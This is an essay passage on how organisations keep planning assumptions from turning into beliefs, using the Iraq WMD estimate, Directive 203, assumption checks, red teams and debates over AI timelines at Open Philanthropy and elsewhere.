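A simple invented case shows how much uncertainty can disappear. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a source is honest, a 70% chance that a country has a weapons programme if he is, and a 70% chance that such a programme has produced a stockpile. The chance that all three hold is

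0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

Suppose analysts write three reports that lead from a source's honesty to the conclusion that a country has a stockpile, and each step is 70% likely if the previous one holds. If the analysts treat each previous conclusion as settled, readers of the last report will see 70%, but this chain of reasoning supports a probability of no more than 34%. The total probability could be higher, because the country could have a stockpile even if the source is lying. An AI organisation could make the same mistake if its forecasters gave early automation a 20% chance, its strategists wrote a plan for that case, and its fundraisers quoted the plan without mentioning the 20%.

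The estimate contained warnings, but some were easy to miss. Readers did not learn until page 13 that the agencies knew even less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War. The public version was even more confident. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that it dropped "we judge" and "we assess" from five key findings, and thought some of the other changes seemed designed to heighten the sense of threat. The commission blamed a clumsy attempt to reconcile two documents officials had written in parallel.

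Senior officials read short daily reports on Iraq, which could seem to confirm one another even when they all came from one source. If an official asked a follow-up question, the answer often went out as another report, which could make the subject look more important to other readers.

### What Directive 203 requires

*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US intelligence analysts to distinguish what their sources report from their own assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, they must state the assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name signs that would change their conclusion. The office first issued these standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the 2015 version remains current, with later technical amendments.

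They must consider plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event would have a large effect. They must also say whether a major judgement differs from earlier ones, and what new information or reasoning changed it. Under this rule, someone whose estimate had drifted from 20% to 43% would have to explain why, though she could do so with arguments she had come to like by repeating them.

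The directive also separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for the judgement is. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, or think an invasion 80% likely on thin evidence. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, a combination that the National Intelligence University says had confused senior readers. They must express likelihood using one of two standard sets of terms.

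| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

These terms would have kept 80,000 readers from each interpreting "likely" differently, but they are too coarse to show a gradual change in belief. A planner whose estimate had risen from 21% to 43% could correctly call her scenario "unlikely" both times. An AI organisation that copied the directive would do better to record numerical probabilities.

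The rules require the agencies to hold annual training and run a permanent programme of reviews. They address layering and the loss of caveats, but no study has shown that analysts who follow them are less likely to start believing their assumptions.

### Checking assumptions

An organisation must know what its assumptions are before it can declare them. *Key Assumptions Check*, a short guide, describes one common method for finding them. A group writes its current conclusion where everyone can see it, then lists every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold. The group challenges each premise and keeps only those the conclusion needs.

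Suppose an AI safety group has decided to fund only projects that will finish by the end of 2028. The obvious assumption is that AI research will be fully automated by then. When members challenge this, they may find that they give it a 20% chance and never meant to treat it as certain. The decision also depends on an unwritten assumption that longer projects would add too little in the other 80% of cases to be worth funding. This second assumption could be false however likely automation by 2028 is. Policy Horizons Canada (2018), a government foresight unit, warns that workshop participants can easily list many assumptions but struggle to identify the central ones.

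*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) describes a CIA paper that tested four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each assumption, the paper covered the evidence for and against it, what was unknown, and what would follow if it was wrong. It also covered any signs that an assumption had once been correct but no longer was. An AI group would need this last step most, since a premise it adopted for good reasons in 2025 may have stopped being true without anyone noticing.

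### Red teams

People who have worked from a premise for years may not challenge it very hard. A red team's job is to argue against it. In one version, called Team A/Team B, two groups develop opposing cases. In another, a devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not she agrees with it.

To test the 2028 premise, an organisation could first ask everyone privately how likely they think it is. Two teams would then receive the same evidence, write opposing cases, and list what would prove each case wrong. After the teams had answered each other, people who had served on neither would decide whether to keep the premise. This is because members of either team may, like the debaters, come to believe the side they had to argue.

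The WMD Commission encouraged the use of red teams and wanted them "licensed to be troublesome". It warned against red teams that only take a harder line, which it considered a flaw in the agencies' Team B exercise of the 1970s. It also thought red teams were not enough on their own, because analysts need to consider other explanations each time they handle a piece of evidence. By the time a red team sees a finished judgement, the evidence against it may already be missing.

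Sincere dissenters can also keep an assumption from becoming a belief, if readers hear their reasons. In 2002 most agencies agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but they disagreed about why. The CIA would not have reached this conclusion without the evidence of the aluminium tubes. The Department of Energy, which had more nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were not for enriching uranium but found Iraq's other activities sufficient. Each agency therefore rejected the argument that the other relied on, and the phrase "most agencies believe" concealed this disagreement.

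### Whether the techniques work

Artner and colleagues looked for evidence and found few studies, with mixed results. In a military college's study from 2000, structured hypothesis testing made analysts much more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment, analysis of competing hypotheses, in which people compare every explanation against the same evidence, reduced bias only among participants with no professional intelligence background. In other experiments, devil's advocates didn't always make people reconsider, and sometimes left them more confident in the view under attack. An organisation that stages a token debate about its 2028 planning assumption could therefore end up more confident in it.

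A later paper, *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), also found no benefit from training analysts in competing hypotheses, and the untrained group was slightly more accurate. But the average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts. An AI organisation could do this with little effort by collecting private forecasts before each planning meeting, which would also make it harder for a cascade to start.

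Artner and colleagues also read samples of finished intelligence papers. Of 29 longer CIA papers from two weeks in July 2014, only six clearly used a structured technique. Papers that used one generally considered a wider range of outcomes, but the reviewers didn't test whether they were more accurate, and more careful authors may have been more likely to use the techniques. Nearly everyone the reviewers interviewed said many analysts found the techniques too slow. In a separate survey of 80 analysts at one agency, a third said they never used them.

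There is some reason to think that assumption checks and red teams draw attention to neglected possibilities, but little evidence that they make probability estimates more accurate. They seem worth using on the few premises that would do an organisation the most harm if wrong, with private forecasts before and after to show whether people's estimates changed.

### Outside reviews at Open Philanthropy

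One safeguard AI organisations have tried is to separate their estimate of how likely a scenario is from their decision about how much priority to give it. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, did this early on. When Holden Karnofsky explained in 2016 why it would devote more attention to AI, he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He didn't need to think it likely to justify the priority, because he thought the stakes were high and few others were working on the problem.

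The organisation also published outside criticism of its research. In 2021 one of its researchers, Joe Carlsmith, estimated a roughly 5% chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The reviewers' estimates ranged from far below 1% to over 75%, and Carlsmith later raised his to over 10%. Reviews like these make it harder for staff to mistake the organisation's view for an expert consensus. They cost money and take up reviewers' time, and an organisation can still choose reviewers whose disagreements it already knows.

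In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes through its AI Worldviews Contest. Entrants could write about how likely AGI was by 2043, or how likely a catastrophe from losing control of AGI would be if it arrived by 2070. A panel of staff judged how much each essay informed their thinking, and the organisation published the range of the panellists' probability estimates, which ran from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043.

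The published credences showed critics what they had to argue against. But the people whose views were being tested also judged the criticisms. If they shared a mistaken premise, they might have been unconvinced by essays that exposed it. One of the two first prizes went to an essay that treated low real interest rates as evidence against transformative AI arriving soon. The award shows that the panel found the essay useful, whether or not its argument was right, but it is little evidence that the panel's forecasts improved.

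### The charge that the timelines were too long

Yudkowsky thinks Open Philanthropy planned around AI timelines that were too long. He mainly criticizes Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, partly by comparison with the human brain and evolution. Yudkowsky told her that her premises were clearly false and that neither of them knew the date, but that if she insisted on knowing the direction of her error, her timelines were too long. He has since harshly criticized people who believed the 2050 dates.

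If he is right, the organisation may have fixed on the slower scenario. A funder that expects to have decades can build up research fields and train students, and each new programme gives its staff another reason to think in decades. The report's length and detail could also have made the slower scenario more convincing, much as 90 pages made the Iraq estimate look well supported.

Some replies defend Cotra's forecast, and others question Yudkowsky's right to criticise it. One critic pointed out that prominent people had also predicted AI too early, and thought Cotra deserved credit for resisting them. He added that Yudkowsky had effectively made forecasts of his own, through a bet about 2030 and a remark that children might not live to see kindergarten. Those forecasts will look worse than Cotra's explicit one if AI capable of destroying humanity arrives after 2037, which the critic thought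 about as likely as not. Another person said Yudkowsky could have rejected Cotra's reasoning without saying whether her forecast was too early or too late. He answered that when someone calls an estimate invalid, it is fair to ask which way it errs.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, and she now defers to people who expect AI even sooner, so her record doesn't suggest a fixed belief. Her 2050 date also began as a forecast, not as a planning assumption. Yudkowsky would need to show that Open Philanthropy's staff revised their timelines more slowly than outsiders who saw the same evidence before he could conclude that its plans had kept those timelines long. Nobody has published that comparison. The dispute does show why safeguards have to work in both directions, since a red team told to challenge only short timelines would have missed this error, if it was one.

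### Adversarial collaboration

An organisation can ask people who already disagree to work out why, instead of appointing critics. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 and reported the results the next year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Over eight weeks, the two groups read, argued and forecast together, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds.

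The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The most useful crux was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but resolving it would have closed only a small part of the gap. The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years, for which the sceptics put the probability of a very bad outcome at about 30% and the worried group put it at about 40%.

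Paying 22 people for eight weeks of work was expensive and barely changed anyone's mind. This may discourage anyone who hopes that more discussion will correct drift. But the project did produce a written record of what each side believed and expected to see by 2030, which people will find harder to reinterpret later. An organisation planning around 2028 could get much of this benefit from two or three sincere sceptics and a short list of questions that will have answers within a year.

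### "Plausible" as a reason to change course

80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, announced in April 2025 that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It wrote that AGI by 2030 was "plausible", though far from guaranteed. It gave separate reasons for acting now, including that people had limited time to influence how AI developed before laws and norms were set.

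The announcement therefore separates probability from priority, but it doesn't put a number on the probability. "Plausible" isn't among Directive 203's terms, and a reader might take it to mean 10% or 50%. This ambiguity matters more for an organisation that gives career advice, because readers will defer to it and may infer a forecast from its change of strategy. AI had been its top-ranked problem since 2016, when it expected AGI later, so the priority clearly didn't depend on AGI coming by 2030. The announcement could have given a range of staff credences in one more sentence, and in the experiments on communicating uncertainty, adding a range reduced trust only slightly.

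### Review dates and written exit conditions

The house owner in Bratman's example could stop assuming the worst when the bills arrived. An organisation can set a similar end point for its own assumptions. The Uncertainty Project's *Assumptions* suggests a template that states what is uncertain, what the organisation will assume, and what it would have to see, by what date, to reconsider.

*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed doing this for everyone worried about AI through a "collective stop loss order", named after the instruction investors give to sell a share if it falls to a set price. The author wasn't sure exactly what would count as an uneventful 2028, so the post left the trigger undefined and asked readers for suggestions. The author also foresaw that if nothing dramatic had happened by then, people could make the excuse that *AI 2027* had prevented it by going viral.

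As other users pointed out, most forecasts put the event after 2028. One user predicted that an uneventful year would make both sides feel vindicated. In the *Consider chilling out in 2028* discussion, someone suggested 2032 or 2034 instead, reasoning that growth in computing power would probably slow by about 2030 if AI hadn't transformed the economy by then. The same person doubted that a single date was much use and expected to make large revisions over the next five years. Another thought that companies' decisions in 2027 and 2028 about whether to build much larger training systems would give an earlier sign.

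The objection is right about the community, but it doesn't rule out a 2028 review for someone whose plan depends on that year. The researcher who filled in the form gave full automation a 20% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by 2036 and 75% by 2050. If 2028 ends without it and she learns nothing else, her new median will be about 2041, the date by which she had originally given it a 60% chance. She should then stop the work that was useful only if automation came by 2028, but she has no reason to stop worrying about AI.

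She could also set a condition that applies sooner. With triple leverage, the 2028 scenario now gets two days of her week. For one day to be right, its decision weight would have to fall to 20%:

3p / (3p + 1 − p) = 0.2, so p ≈ 8%

Her odds would have to fall from 1:4 to 1:12, so she needs to name an observation that is three times as likely if automation isn't coming by 2028 as if it is. For example, she might think there is a 90% chance that independent evaluators will report no further speed-up in AI research by the end of 2027 if automation isn't coming by 2028, and a 30% chance if it is. If they report that, she cuts back to one day. She should also write down what would make her do more, or the rule will only push her towards later dates.

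An organization can decide in advance what would make it drop a planning assumption. Such a rule can help counter the tendency to keep a premise after the reasons for it have gone. The evidence comes from business decisions. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people were less likely to keep putting money into a failing choice if they had set a minimum target in advance and agreed to change course if they missed it. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI timelines.

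The rule could also lead her to cut her work just when it mattered most. On her own figures, there is a 30% chance that she would see the discouraging report even if automation were about to arrive. An organisation could reduce that risk by holding a review when the condition is met, before cutting any work, and letting someone whose job doesn't depend on the answer make the decision.
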